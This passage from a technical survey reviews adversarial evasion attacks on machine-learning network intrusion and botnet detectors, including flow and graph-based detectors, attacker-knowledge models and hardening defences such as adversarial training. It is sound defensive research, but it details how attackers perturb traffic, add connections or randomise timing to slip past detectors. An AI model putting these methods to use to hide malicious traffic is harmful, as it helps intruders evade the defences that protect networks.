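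$$\min_\delta \max_{\lambda,\mu} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \sum_j \left(\lambda_j \zeta_j + \tfrac{\rho_j}{2}\,\zeta_j^2\right) + \mu\,\xi + \tfrac{\varrho}{2}\,\xi^2$$

Roughly, $\zeta_j$ measures how badly the example breaks rule $j$, and $\xi$ measures how far it is from fooling the model. The weights $\lambda_j$ and $\mu$ grow while their conditions are unmet, so a rule that the attack keeps breaking gets more weight. C-PGD gives every rule the same weight throughout.

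On the intrusion dataset, this attack succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for MoEvA2 and 2.2% for plain PGD. When both attacks ran for more steps and MoEvA2 used a larger population, their success rates were almost equal, at 94.4% and 95.6%. This attack is much faster per step, but the experiment doesn't show that it finds more evasions when MoEvA2 runs the larger search. It is also unclear whether growing weights would help with 360 rules.

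### One change for every flow

The attacks described so far calculate a separate change for each example. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every example. In 2018, Apruzzese and Colajanni tested fixed increases that were universal in this sense, but they chose the sizes by hand. Newer methods use gradients to find universal perturbations.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a neural network that they had trained as a detector with reinforcement learning. They used two days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, not CTU-13, and divided its 76 features into three groups:

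- **Changed directly:** packets and bytes in each direction, and duration.
- **Recalculated:** eight features that depend on these, such as bytes per second and average packet size.
- **Fixed:** the other 63.

The method starts with a shared change of zero and goes through a small sample of flows. Whenever the change fails to alter a flow's label, the method takes a gradient step for that flow, adds it to the change, and trims the total to stay within the limit. The change gradually becomes effective against many flows at once.

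At the largest limits, the detector missed about 40% of attack flows, roughly the same share as with attacks that tailored the change to each flow. A customised version of the attack raised this to about 90%. It looks for a change that affects the neural network's internal outputs similarly alone and when combined with a flow, so that the change dominates the decision.

The constraints reduced the effect of one tailored attack, an iterated form of the fast gradient method, by more than 50%. Results without them would have greatly overstated what an attacker could do.

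The recalculation is still incomplete because the method leaves the dataset's average gap between packets fixed, although this normally changes with the duration or the number of packets. The same problem affects some of the packet-length statistics. Some of the altered flows therefore have inconsistent feature values, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how many evasions would survive a full recalculation.

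Nishad and colleagues also built a universal version of their attack. On their intrusion dataset, it changed the label of 58.3% of new examples, compared with 10.3% for an older method that handles only linear constraints. These examples were normal traffic that the model then labelled as anomalous. Such errors would flood an operator with false alarms, which could help an attacker, but the result doesn't show that the method could hide a bot.

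## Attackers with limited knowledge, and attacks carried through to real traffic

FENCE and MoEvA2 use the detector's gradient or scores to choose their changes, and they edit feature vectors directly. An outsider who has infected one machine in a company usually can't do either, and controls only the packets that machine sends. In tests with more limited attackers, some malicious traffic still gets through, from under a third to nearly all of it depending on the test. Most of these tests edited flow records, so they provide little evidence about working networks.

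### Five things an attacker might have

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues set out what an attacker on a company's network could realistically know and do. They list five "powers", each of which an attacker may have fully, partly or not at all:

| Power | What it allows | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading the data helps to build a similar detector, and adding to it allows poisoning | Unlikely, because the data are on a protected machine or with the vendor |
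| Features | Choosing changes that the detector will register | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is hard to get |
| Trained model | White-box attacks | Unlikely, because few machines can even contact the detector |
| Queries | Trying inputs and learning how the detector labels them | A few uncertain answers are possible, unlimited ones usually require a private copy |
| Manipulation depth | Changing packets, or changing the features themselves | Changing packets is realistic, changing features requires control of the detector's own software |

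These ratings come from reasoning about how companies run their networks, not from data on real intrusions.

Partial knowledge of the features is the easiest power for an attacker to get. Flow detectors all work from similar records, so an expert can guess that duration, packet counts and byte counts are probably among the features. Even stolen training data may not reveal the full list of features. If a company stores packet captures and calculates the features just before training, the thief gets only the packets.

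Querying is difficult for two reasons. Each query is itself suspicious traffic, so a careful attacker sends few of them and spreads them over days or weeks. The attacker also can't normally see the alerts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions:

- The detector may automatically block what it flags, so the attacker can see which connections get through.
- The attacker may gain access to the detector's logs, which normally only administrators can read.
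- The attacker may buy the same commercial product and test it privately, after finding out which product the company uses.

They consider the second unlikely and the third feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers. Automatic blocking is common, but the attacker has to know that the detector triggers it.

Buying a detector exposes a company to different risks from building one. An attacker can buy a commercial detector and practise on it, but the vendor holds the training data. An attacker who broke into the vendor could threaten all of its customers at once. A detector built in-house is not for sale, but its training data are somewhere on the company's own network.

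Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

### Few published attacks fit that description

The same paper uses the five powers to classify attacks published up to March 2021, in a table with 39 entries. The attacker knows the trained model completely in 18 entries and changes packets instead of features in only five. Just one entry, a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, matches the most realistic attacker on all five powers. It changed the content of packets and lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

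The table also records whether researchers checked that their altered samples were possible and still malicious. They did so in only three of the 18 white-box entries, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, compared with 14 of the other 21. White-box studies often borrowed their methods from image recognition, which may explain the difference.

Seven entries use CTU-13, but only the reinforcement-learning attack by Wu and colleagues changed packets. Apruzzese and colleagues rate it as realistic but less feasible than Aiken and Scott-Hayward's, because Wu's attack needs feedback from the detector. They consider its few dozen queries acceptable, since so few are unlikely to make security staff investigate the infected machine by hand. However, a company that gets few alerts might investigate every one.

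They rate a 2018 poisoning attack by Li and colleagues as unrealistic. The attack cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%, but the attacker could read the whole training set and add to it.

The ratings are sometimes hard to reconcile with the papers. The table lists one version of the FENCE attack as having unlimited queries and partial knowledge of the features. Chernikova and Oprea instead describe an attacker who knows the features but not the model or its training data, and who relies on transfer.

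### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the detector has to develop the attack on a substitute model, and the attack will transfer to the detector only if the two models make similar mistakes.

Chernikova and Oprea crafted examples against one neural network and tried them on four other models, trained on different data. One was a random forest, one was logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), and two were neural networks with other designs. They also varied the ratio of benign to malicious examples in training:

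| Benign examples per malicious one | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network 2 | Neural network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 40.0% | 57.6% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 66.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| 15 | 90.2% | 60.9% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| 25 | 68.8% | 47.6% | 51.4% | 45.3% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 96.0% | 97.1% |

These results come from Chernikova and Oprea's classifier of malicious web domains; the paper reports no transfer test on CTU-13. Their aggregated CTU-13 data were about as imbalanced as the data in the last row, but the features and the task were different, so we can't assume the 94.8% applies to CTU-13.

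Chernikova and Oprea write that transfer increases with the class imbalance, but transfer drops in all four columns at a ratio of 25. The original neural network performed best at that ratio, with an area under the ROC curve of 93%, and worst at a ratio of 50, with 83%. These scores fit their other explanation, that weaker models are easier to fool. That explanation is incomplete, because transfer was also low with balanced classes, where the network scored only 89%.

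They also don't report how many of the original malicious domains the other models detected. A model trained on 50 benign examples for every malicious one may miss many malicious domains even without an attack, and those misses would make transfer look more successful than it was.

Geiginger and Zseby found in 2024 that transfer also depends on the attack method. They compared the fast gradient sign method with HopSkipJump, which needs only the labels that a model returns. HopSkipJump's examples generally didn't transfer well to models trained on different data. Those from the fast gradient sign method did, but their feature values were far outside the normal range for botnet traffic.

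A likely reason is that HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that crosses one model's decision boundary, and a second model's boundary is in a slightly different place. A larger change is more likely to cross both but also makes the traffic more unusual. An attacker who can't query the target model may therefore have to choose between examples that transfer and examples that look ordinary.

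### A 2026 test on Internet-of-Things traffic

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on traffic from networks of connected devices. Their attacker is an outsider who knows roughly what the target network looks like and builds a similar one to collect training data. They split each of two public datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, equally between the attacker and the defender.

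Each side trained four kinds of model: a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours and XGBoost. K-nearest neighbours labels a flow according to the most similar training flows, and XGBoost builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Before the attack, all the models scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1.

The attack shifts a malicious flow's duration, packets sent and bytes sent towards the average benign values. It changes as few of the three as it can, recalculates five features that depend on them, and leaves the other five alone. The table shows the share of altered flows that the defender's models still detected:

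| Defender's model | Substitute: nearest neighbours | Substitute: random forest | Substitute: decision tree | Substitute: XGBoost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Random forest | 56% | 49% | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Decision tree | 55% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 53% | 69% | 63% | 64% |

The random forest was the most effective substitute against every defender, so an attacker would not have needed to know the defender's model type. Results differed greatly between attack types, which the averages don't show. XGBoost's detection rate for floods from many machines fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four models.

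The changes were small. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds across attack types and models. Many examples succeeded at the first, smallest step. The fixed increases that Apruzzese and colleagues used on CTU-13 had a similar effect, which again suggests that these detectors rely on narrow ranges of values.

The experiment gives the attacker an important advantage because both halves of each dataset come from the same test network and contain the same attacks. The attacker's substitute model therefore trains on data almost identical to the defender's. The two models' scores differed by about one percentage point at most. An outsider who had to imitate the network from public information would probably build a worse substitute.

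Debicha and colleagues describe how an attacker could make such changes in real traffic, but their algorithm edits flow records. It can also reduce the number of packets or bytes, which might stop some attacks from working, especially floods, because a lower packet rate does less damage. They use rules to keep the feature values consistent, but they don't measure whether the altered attack still does harm.

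### Attempts to keep the traffic workable

Debicha had already tried a similar approach on botnet traffic. *Adv-Bot* (2023) aims to create traffic that evades a detector the attacker has no access to, while the bot still does everything its owner wants. Debicha's doctoral thesis, *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (2023), has a chapter on the method. He used CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, trained separate models for the attacker and the defender on each dataset, and recalculated dependent features after each change.

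*Adv-Bot* concludes that such an attacker can fool machine-learning detectors. For CTU-13, its attacker is closer to a real outsider than the one in FENCE, who needs the neural network's gradient. But recalculating the features shows only that the numbers in a record are consistent with each other, and someone would have to run the malware to show that it still works.

A second approach mainly changes the timing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, extends their 2020 paper. Their attacker doesn't know the model but can query it, and learns only whether it classified each flow as benign or malicious. They assume the attacker can tell this from whether the target replies, which requires the detector to block the flows it flags.

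One study used five query-based methods to attack three kinds of neural network, each more than 98.7% accurate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacks could alter 22 of the 65 features, mostly the gaps between packets and the active and idle times. An altered flow counted as a failure if any feature changed by more than 20%, or if the averages and spreads were inconsistent with the minimums and maximums. Under these rules, at most 35.7% of attacks succeeded.

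Their attacker is less restricted than "timing only" suggests. The 22 features include some packet and byte averages, and the gaps between packets coming back from the other computer, which the attacker may not control. The rules also allow some inconsistencies. The detectors used packets per second and the gaps between packets in either direction. The attack left these features unchanged, though they would usually change if a sender altered the gaps between its packets. The 35.7% may therefore include flows that no real connection could produce.

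Geiginger and Zseby checked both kinds of requirement on botnet data. They tested each altered flow for plausibility against protocol rules and traffic statistics, and used a "bot check" to test whether it was still a valid bot sample. Both attack methods produced plausible flows, and detection rates fell significantly on two datasets.

The results show why a plausibility check isn't enough on its own. The fast gradient examples obeyed the rules but had values that botnets don't normally produce, so a defence with a second detector that looks for unusual traffic might catch them.

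### Changing packets instead of records

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the packets and then calculated the features from the changed traffic. They criticize earlier attacks for editing features directly, assuming too much knowledge of the detector, or ignoring the overhead of changing traffic.

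They tested two attackers. The grey-box attacker knows which features the detector uses, and the black-box attacker has to guess them from general knowledge of the field. Neither knows the model or sees its output, so both train a substitute. The attack looks for altered traffic $\hat{t}$ that minimises

$$C'(E'(\hat{t})) + \lambda \, L(\hat{t}, t), \qquad \hat{t} \in M_s(t)$$

Here $t$ is the original traffic, $E'$ is the attacker's version of the feature calculation, and $C'$ is the substitute's maliciousness score. $L$ measures how much the traffic has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L$. $M_s(t)$ contains only changes that should leave the attack working.

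This is hard to solve directly because the feature calculation has no useful gradient. Han and colleagues therefore first use a generative model to find feature vectors that the substitute classifies with low confidence, then search for packet changes that bring the traffic's features as close as possible to those vectors. The resulting features may not match the vectors exactly, but they come from actual packets.

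Against Kitsune, a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like, more than 97% of malicious traffic evaded detection in half of the cases. That figure is not an average, because it excludes the other half. The high rate shows that a detector can work from packets and still be evaded often. The same study also tested six common types of classifier, with features calculated from packets and from flows.

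The method targets detectors that ignore packet content. Han and colleagues say these detectors are mainly suited to detecting attacks that rely on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and botnets. Apruzzese and colleagues list a 2020 version of the work as needing hundreds of queries, but the 2021 paper says the attacker doesn't need the detector's output. The method may have changed between versions.

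The table compares the studies that tried to keep the altered traffic workable:

| Study | What the attacker has | What the researchers checked or required | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adv-Bot* | A substitute trained on similar data | Dependent features recalculated | CTU-13, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Altered botnet flows fooled the detectors |
| Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras | A benign-or-malicious answer to each query | Changes of at most 20%, consistent timing statistics | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Up to 35.7% success |
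| Geiginger and Zseby | Repeated queries, or a substitute | Protocol rules, traffic statistics, still a valid bot sample | Two botnet datasets | Detection fell significantly, transfer depended on the method |
| Han and colleagues | Known or guessed features, and a substitute | Packet changes meant to preserve the attack, at limited cost | Traffic used to test Kitsune and other detectors | Over 97% evasion in half of the Kitsune cases |
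| Debicha and colleagues | A substitute trained on half of the same dataset | Valid ranges, dependent features recalculated | BoT-IoT, ToN-IoT | Average detection of 49% to 64% |

The results can't be used to rank the methods, because the detectors, datasets and rules all differ. The timing study's low success rate may be due as much to its 20% limit as to any strength of its detectors.

### Traffic generated by a diffusion model

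NetDiffuser, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2026, is a white-box attack on feature vectors. It is designed to make altered flows resemble real ones closely enough to pass a filter for adversarial examples. It sorts the features by how strongly they correlate and targets those that depend least on the others. While a diffusion model generates the record step by step, the attack adjusts it to make a wrong label more likely.

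Kumar and colleagues tested NetDiffuser on three intrusion datasets, none of them CTU-13. They report a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than standard attacks. However, they calculate success from the detector's accuracy after a filter called MANDA removes suspected adversarial examples. The next table shows accuracy before and after the filter for two of their networks. The 29.93 figure comes from the second row.

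| Network and dataset | No attack | Fast gradient | NetDiffuser | Fast gradient, filtered | NetDiffuser, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, UNSW-NB15 | 89.1% | 16.4% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 46.8% |
| Five hidden layers, CICDDoS2019 | 99.8% | 66.0% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 64.4% |

In the second row, NetDiffuser hardly fooled the detector. Accuracy fell sharply only after filtering, so the headline figure mostly reflects a failure of the filter. In all 36 of the paper's comparisons, the standard attack reduced the detector's unfiltered accuracy more than the matching version of NetDiffuser did.

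Kumar and colleagues present the smaller drop as an advantage, because a sudden loss of accuracy might alert the operators. But operators can't measure a detector's accuracy on live traffic without the correct labels. They would notice missed attacks only through the consequences or another defence.

NetDiffuser produces records that are statistically much closer to real traffic. The researchers measured this for whole sets of records and also inspected a sample by hand. A set can have realistic averages and correlations even if some of its records are impossible. For example, the method treats the minimum packet length as fairly independent of the mean, but the minimum can't exceed the mean.

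### Edited records, recorded packets and live networks

An evasion test can use edited records, altered recordings or a live network, and the experiments described so far used only the first two. *Adv-Bot*, the timing study, the Vienna study by Geiginger and Zseby, the Internet-of-Things study and NetDiffuser edited flow records or feature vectors, so they don't show that a bot could produce the altered traffic.

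*Beyond Attack Success Rate* found that, at the largest allowed change, almost all the successful evasions that altered traffic volumes, alone or with other features, broke at least one of the relationships tested. Records recalculated from packets broke none. A high success rate on edited records can therefore come almost entirely from impossible flows.

Changing packets in recorded traffic, as Wu and colleagues did with CTU-13, avoids most such contradictions because the features are calculated from the altered packets. But the recording doesn't show how the other computer would respond to those packets. In live traffic, that computer might reply differently, request data again or close the connection, and each response would change the flow. The malware might also fail in a way that the recording doesn't show.

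A live test would need working malware, a computer that responds to it, and a detector that processes the traffic as it arrives. *DeepRed* (2025) comes closer to this with a command-and-control framework for testing detectors through several stages of an attack. It criticises earlier work for making unrealistic assumptions about attackers and for changing flows even though the malicious activity happens in packets. For industrial control systems, *FEVA-ICS* (2026) requires adversarial examples to remain functional and physically plausible.

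Even a successful live test would apply only to one detector on one network. Other defences might still notice the infected machine.

### Evidence from outside research

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how researchers fooled a widely used security product, the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers worked out much of how the model made its decisions, then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Anyone can install Chrome and test pages on it without limit, but attackers don't have that access to a network detector on a company's own server. The study is therefore weak evidence about evading botnet detectors.

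Criminals change their network behaviour to avoid detection. In April 2026, *Deep Dive*, a security forum post by DarkWeb_Monitor_Eve (2026), relayed a report by the security company Cisco Talos on PowMix, a botnet that had been targeting workers in the Czech Republic since late 2025. PowMix varies the time between contacts with its controller, which defeats simple rules that look for a regular interval.

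The post is a second-hand account, and it doesn't show that PowMix's makers were trying to evade a machine-learning detector. Random intervals are a simple way to evade a fixed rule and require no substitute model or optimisation. They could also weaken a learned detector that depends on regular contact, such as the one Oškera and colleagues tested on CTU-13, but the post describes no such test.

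Criminals may choose simple methods because evasion takes effort and can make a botnet less useful to its owner. In 2008, *Towards Systematic Evaluation of the Evadability* distinguished these two drawbacks. Random delays are easy to implement and do little to reduce the botnet's usefulness. An optimised attack takes more work, and the owner may not know whether the target uses a machine-learning detector.

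Companies don't seem to treat the threat as urgent either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite interviews with businesses that knew about adversarial attacks but did not make them a top priority, and attribute this to a lack of defences that work in practice. The low priority doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because a successful evasion leaves no alert and defenders could easily miss it or mistake it for an ordinary detection failure.

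## Attacks on detectors that read the network as a graph

The detectors described so far score each flow, or each machine's time window, separately. A graph-based detector takes in many flows at once and also uses information about which machines communicate with each other. In a 2024 study, such detectors withstood the fixed increases in duration, bytes and packets that defeat random forests on CTU-13, but they missed many botnet flows once the attacker added ordinary-looking connections. A later defence restored most of the lost detection for at least one botnet family, but its evaluation didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence.

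### Turning flows into a graph

A flow graph represents each endpoint as a node and each flow as an edge linking two nodes. The definition of an endpoint strongly affects the attacks below. The simplest version has one node per machine, but *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) makes a node for every combination of address and port, so a single machine can become thousands of nodes.

In a line graph, each flow becomes a node, and an edge links two flows that share an endpoint. This suits the many graph models that can only use node features, but the graph can become very large. An endpoint with 100 flows produces 4,950 edges.

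Graphs help because some attacks are easier to recognise from the pattern their flows form than from each flow alone. In a port scan, each flow may look harmless, but together the flows form a star around one machine.

### How E-GraphSAGE labels a flow

E-GraphSAGE is a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each node that summarises its surroundings. Flow records describe connections rather than endpoints, so every node starts with a vector of ones. The network then averages the features of all the flows at each node $v$:

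$$m_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} e_{uv}$$

Here $e_{uv}$ is the feature vector of the flow between $u$ and $v$, and $|N(v)|$ is the number of flows at $v$. Each layer combines this average with the node's previous vector, using trained weights, and replaces negative results with zero. Lo and colleagues use two such layers to bring in information from two steps away. The network represents a flow by joining the vectors of its two endpoints, and a final layer turns the result into a probability that the flow is malicious.

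In the published algorithm, a flow's own features therefore count only through the averages at its two ends. Suppose a network has four hosts and the only feature is bytes. Host A is infected and sends malicious flows of 100 bytes to B and C, while B and D exchange a benign flow of 5,000 bytes. The attacker then adds a benign 5,000-byte flow from A to D. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the trained weights and the second layer.)

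| Host | Average bytes before | Average bytes after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,733 |
| B | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| D | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The averages at the ends of the malicious flow from A to C have changed from (100, 100) to (1,733, 100), although the flow's own record is the same.

### Why changes to flow values did little

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) first repeats Apruzzese and Colajanni's fixed-step test on a random forest and two graph models, E-GraphSAGE and the similar LineGraphSAGE, which uses line graphs. At the largest step on CTU-13, the forest detected only about 10% of malicious flows, while the graph models' detection rates fell very little. On ToN-IoT, the forest's detection rate fell less than on CTU-13, and the graph models' rates didn't fall at all.

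Venturi and colleagues credit the graph structure. The four-host example shows how this could work. Adding 20 bytes to each malicious flow would raise A's average only from 100 to 120, far less than adding the benign flow did.

Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. The test altered every malicious flow, so averaging dilutes the change only at endpoints that also have benign flows. The graph models are also neural networks, which don't have a forest's hard cut-offs. In the 2020 study by Apruzzese and colleagues, a neural network without a graph also caught more altered CTU-13 flows than the forests did. The 2024 comparison included no such network, so its results can't separate the effect of averaging from that of using a neural network.

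Earlier results are similar, with one exception. Venturi and colleagues cite a graph detector by Pujol-Perich and colleagues that kept an F1 score of 0.99 when an attacker added up to 200 bytes to packets and two seconds to the gaps between them. They also cite a feature attack that cut another graph detector's precision from 0.85 to 0.5, though its designers didn't check whether real traffic could produce the changes.

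### Adding connections and nodes

The attacker in the 2024 study has infected at least one machine and knows some of the network's other endpoints. The attacker assumes that a graph-based detector is in use but doesn't know its parameters or its full list of features, and has no access to the flow exporter or the program that builds the graph. Removing flows from the graph would require such access, so the researchers tested only additions:

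| Addition | Amount |
|---|---|
| Benign flows from compromised nodes to random destinations | 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per compromised node |
| Malicious flows from compromised nodes to random destinations | 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per compromised node |
| Benign flows from compromised nodes to new nodes | 1 to 1,000 new nodes, with 1, 5 or 20 flows to each |

They also describe sending packets under another machine's address, but left this out because many networks block it.

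These attacks avoid a problem with most of the earlier ones because they leave the original malicious flows unchanged. The malware still works, and no features need recalculating. However, the researchers didn't send any traffic. They copied benign records from the test set and replaced the source address and port with those of a compromised node.

### How much traffic one added flow per node means

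Venturi and colleagues' own counts suggest that evading detection takes more than a negligible number of new connections, although they conclude otherwise. They count each combination of address and port as a "compromised node", so one machine can account for many nodes. The Neris test set has 13,755 compromised nodes, but CTU-13's three Neris scenarios have at most 12 infected machines between them.

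| Family | Malicious test flows | Added at 1 per node | Added at 20 per node | E-GraphSAGE detection before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 20,284 | 13,755 | 275,100 | 84.6% |
| Rbot | 6,877 | 3,404 | 68,080 | 98.8% |
| Virut | 1,797 | 1,739 | 34,780 | 87.6% |
| Menti | 204 | 201 | 4,020 | 99.8% |
| Murlo | 266 | 262 | 5,240 | 96.2% |

For Virut, Menti and Murlo, the smallest attack adds almost one benign flow for every malicious one. It works so well partly because most of these nodes have about one malicious flow each, so a single benign flow makes up half of the average.

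The added flow also has to start from the same port as the malicious one. Computers normally pick a new source port for each outgoing connection, which would create a new node and leave the old node's average unchanged. Someone who controls the machine can still carry out the attack, but opening one extra connection is not enough.

### How far detection fell

Adding one benign flow per compromised node reduced E-GraphSAGE's detection of the CTU-13 botnets to levels that Venturi and colleagues call insufficient. LineGraphSAGE resisted the attack better, but its detection fell below 50% in most cases with more than five added flows per node.

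Adding malicious flows lowered E-GraphSAGE's detection rate more gradually. For Neris and Menti, the rate rose again at the largest numbers of added flows. The researchers think that so many malicious flows formed a pattern the detector recognised.

Adding new nodes was the least effective way to evade detection. Adding one made no visible difference to E-GraphSAGE, but adding 1,000 with 20 flows each brought its detection rate close to zero for almost every type of attack. Those 20,000 added flows amount to about 75 for each malicious flow in the Murlo test set. Most LineGraphSAGE detectors withstood this change, but the one for Murlo did not.

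Galli, Venturi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2025 conference paper, give figures by family for LineGraphSAGE. They added benign flows chosen either at random or with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each flow influences the model. The last two columns below follow from their reported losses, averaged over 1 to 20 added flows per node:

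| Family | Detection before the attack | Random flows added | Influential flows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 76.7% | 71% | 69% |
| Rbot | 99.2% | 81% | 76% |
| Virut | 90.7% | 82% | 78% |
| Menti | 92.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Murlo | 95.8% | 32% | 10% |

The losses were largest for Menti and Murlo, which have the smallest graphs. The losses for the other three families are too small to fit the 2024 finding that LineGraphSAGE usually falls below 50% with more than five added flows, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Galli and colleagues say their attacker has no insight into the model's parameters, but they calculated the influence scores on the target detector itself, using integrated gradients, which needs the model's gradient. The last column therefore describes a much better-informed attacker than the column before it.

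On ToN-IoT, adding benign flows in any amount did not affect the detector for denial-of-service floods. Venturi and colleagues suggest that having only 202 compromised nodes limited the attacker. An earlier study by the same group, *Practical Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks in Network Intrusion Detection* (Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023), offers another possible reason. It gave E-GraphSAGE only short stretches of traffic, which hide most of an attack's structure, and the flood detector still scored almost perfectly. This suggests that the detector relied on the flows' own features and hardly used the graph.

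The same experiment gives reason to doubt the high scores measured before any attack. For Neris, the F1 score fell from 0.985 on the complete test graph to 0.671 on one-second graphs, while for Virut it barely changed. A detector on a live network can't wait hours for a complete graph, but the 2024 attack study built one graph from each whole test set.

### Results from other research groups

In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked three other graph detectors by adding connections. One of them, VGRNN, missed 12% of attack events in the public LANL dataset before any connections were added and all of them after five were added. On traffic from a real company, 50 added connections raised the share of missed events only from 3% to 4%.

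The detectors flagged so much of the company's normal traffic that the connections meant to hide an attack also raised alerts. In one test, a detector caught 528 attack events but raised more than 1.5 million false alarms. Wang and colleagues note the paradox that a less accurate detector can be harder to evade.

An attacker can also add connections to cause false alarms. In *Towards Problem Space-constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Mouzaoui, Han and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2024 study for placing its connections at random. Their attacker can calculate the model's error and adds the connections that raise it most. On another dataset, BoT-IoT, adding 50 such connections raised E-GraphSAGE's false positive rate from 2% to 16%. They expect that adding benign connections could similarly hide a malicious flow, but they had not yet tested this.

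Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, argue that testing with artificial changes and on single datasets makes graph detectors look more resilient than they are. They propose using language models to filter out suspicious flows before the detector processes them. A related poster, *Enhancing GNN Robustness for Network Intrusion Detection via Agent-based Analysis* (2025), reports that such a filter helped against nodes added to the graph.

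### Training on rearranged benign flows

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, tried to fix the weakness through training. They presented the defence in 2025 and posted the paper online in August 2026. It applies adversarial training to the graph's structure, in two phases of 100 passes through the data each:

1. E-GraphSAGE trains on the unaltered graph, so that it first learns what normal and malicious traffic look like.
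2. Training continues with extra benign flows. Each is a copy of a real one, with both endpoints replaced by nodes that have very few connections. The number of copies grows every 20 passes.

In the four-host example, C and D have one flow each before the attack. The defender could copy the benign flow between B and D and place it between C and D. C's average would rise from 100 to 2,550 bytes, but the flow from A to C would keep its malicious label. The detector thus learns that a malicious flow can have benign neighbours. The defender doesn't need to know which machines are infected or to have examples of the attack.

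The defence cost little on unaltered traffic:

| Family | F1, original | F1, hardened | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.880 | 0.891 | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Rbot | 0.989 | 0.989 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Virut | 0.945 | 0.945 | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| Menti | 0.996 | 0.996 | 100% | 100% |
| Murlo | 0.984 | 0.991 | 97.7% | 99.5% |

The average F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. These differences are too small to count as real improvements. Murlo's gain, for example, is four more flows out of 221. Virut's F1 score did not change, but its precision fell from 0.979 to 0.947, which means false alarms rose from roughly 130 to 340. That increase could matter on a real network, where benign flows are far more common than in this test set.

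The best result under attack was for Menti. When the attack added benign flows, the original detector caught an average of 2.7% of malicious flows and the hardened one caught 92.6%. Galli and colleagues also highlight clear improvements for Rbot, Murlo, and the flood and password attacks in ToN-IoT.

Neris and Virut are missing from that list. Even without an attack, detection is weakest on Neris, the largest family in CTU-13, where even the hardened detector misses about 16% of flows. Menti's traffic, by contrast, comes from a single infected machine and is very repetitive. No hardened detector caught everything under attack.

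The tests with attacks measured only the detection rate for malicious flows, not false alarms, so they don't show whether the hardened detectors also flagged the benign flows that the attacker added.

### Did the attacker know about the defence?

The attacker in these tests doesn't know the detector's configuration, can't see its output and uses the same three attacks as in 2024. The training examples closely resemble the most damaging of those attacks, because both add copied benign flows to the graph. The large gain for Menti is therefore only weak evidence that the defence would withstand an attack designed to get around it.

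Galli and colleagues warn in the same paper that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble its training examples and can create a false sense of robustness. They also point out that adaptive attackers can still exploit graph models with specially hardened designs. They didn't test their own defence against an adaptive attacker, or against flows chosen with integrated gradients, which they had already found to be more damaging than random ones.

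## Defences and how well they were tested

Most published defences for flow detectors work well against the attack their designers chose to test them against. On CTU-13, retraining cut the MoEvA2 attack's success rate against a neural network from 100% to 0.8%, and a modified random forest caught twice as many altered flows as a plain one. But few researchers have tried attacks built to get around a defence, and some don't report how many extra false alarms the defence causes.

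### Training a second forest on the first one's votes

In 2019, Apruzzese and colleagues designed a distilled random forest to resist the fixed increases from their own attack. The method uses two forests. The first is trained on the ordinary labels, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Its trees then vote on every flow, and the share that vote "malicious" becomes the flow's new label. For example, if 69 of 100 trees vote "malicious", the new label is 0.69.

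The second forest learns to predict these shares and serves as the detector, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1. The new labels reflect how much a flow resembles each class, so a slight change to the flow should shift the prediction slightly instead of flipping it.

The researchers tested three forests on unaltered flows and on the 810 altered test sets. One of the three was a plain forest retrained with a tenth of the altered flows:

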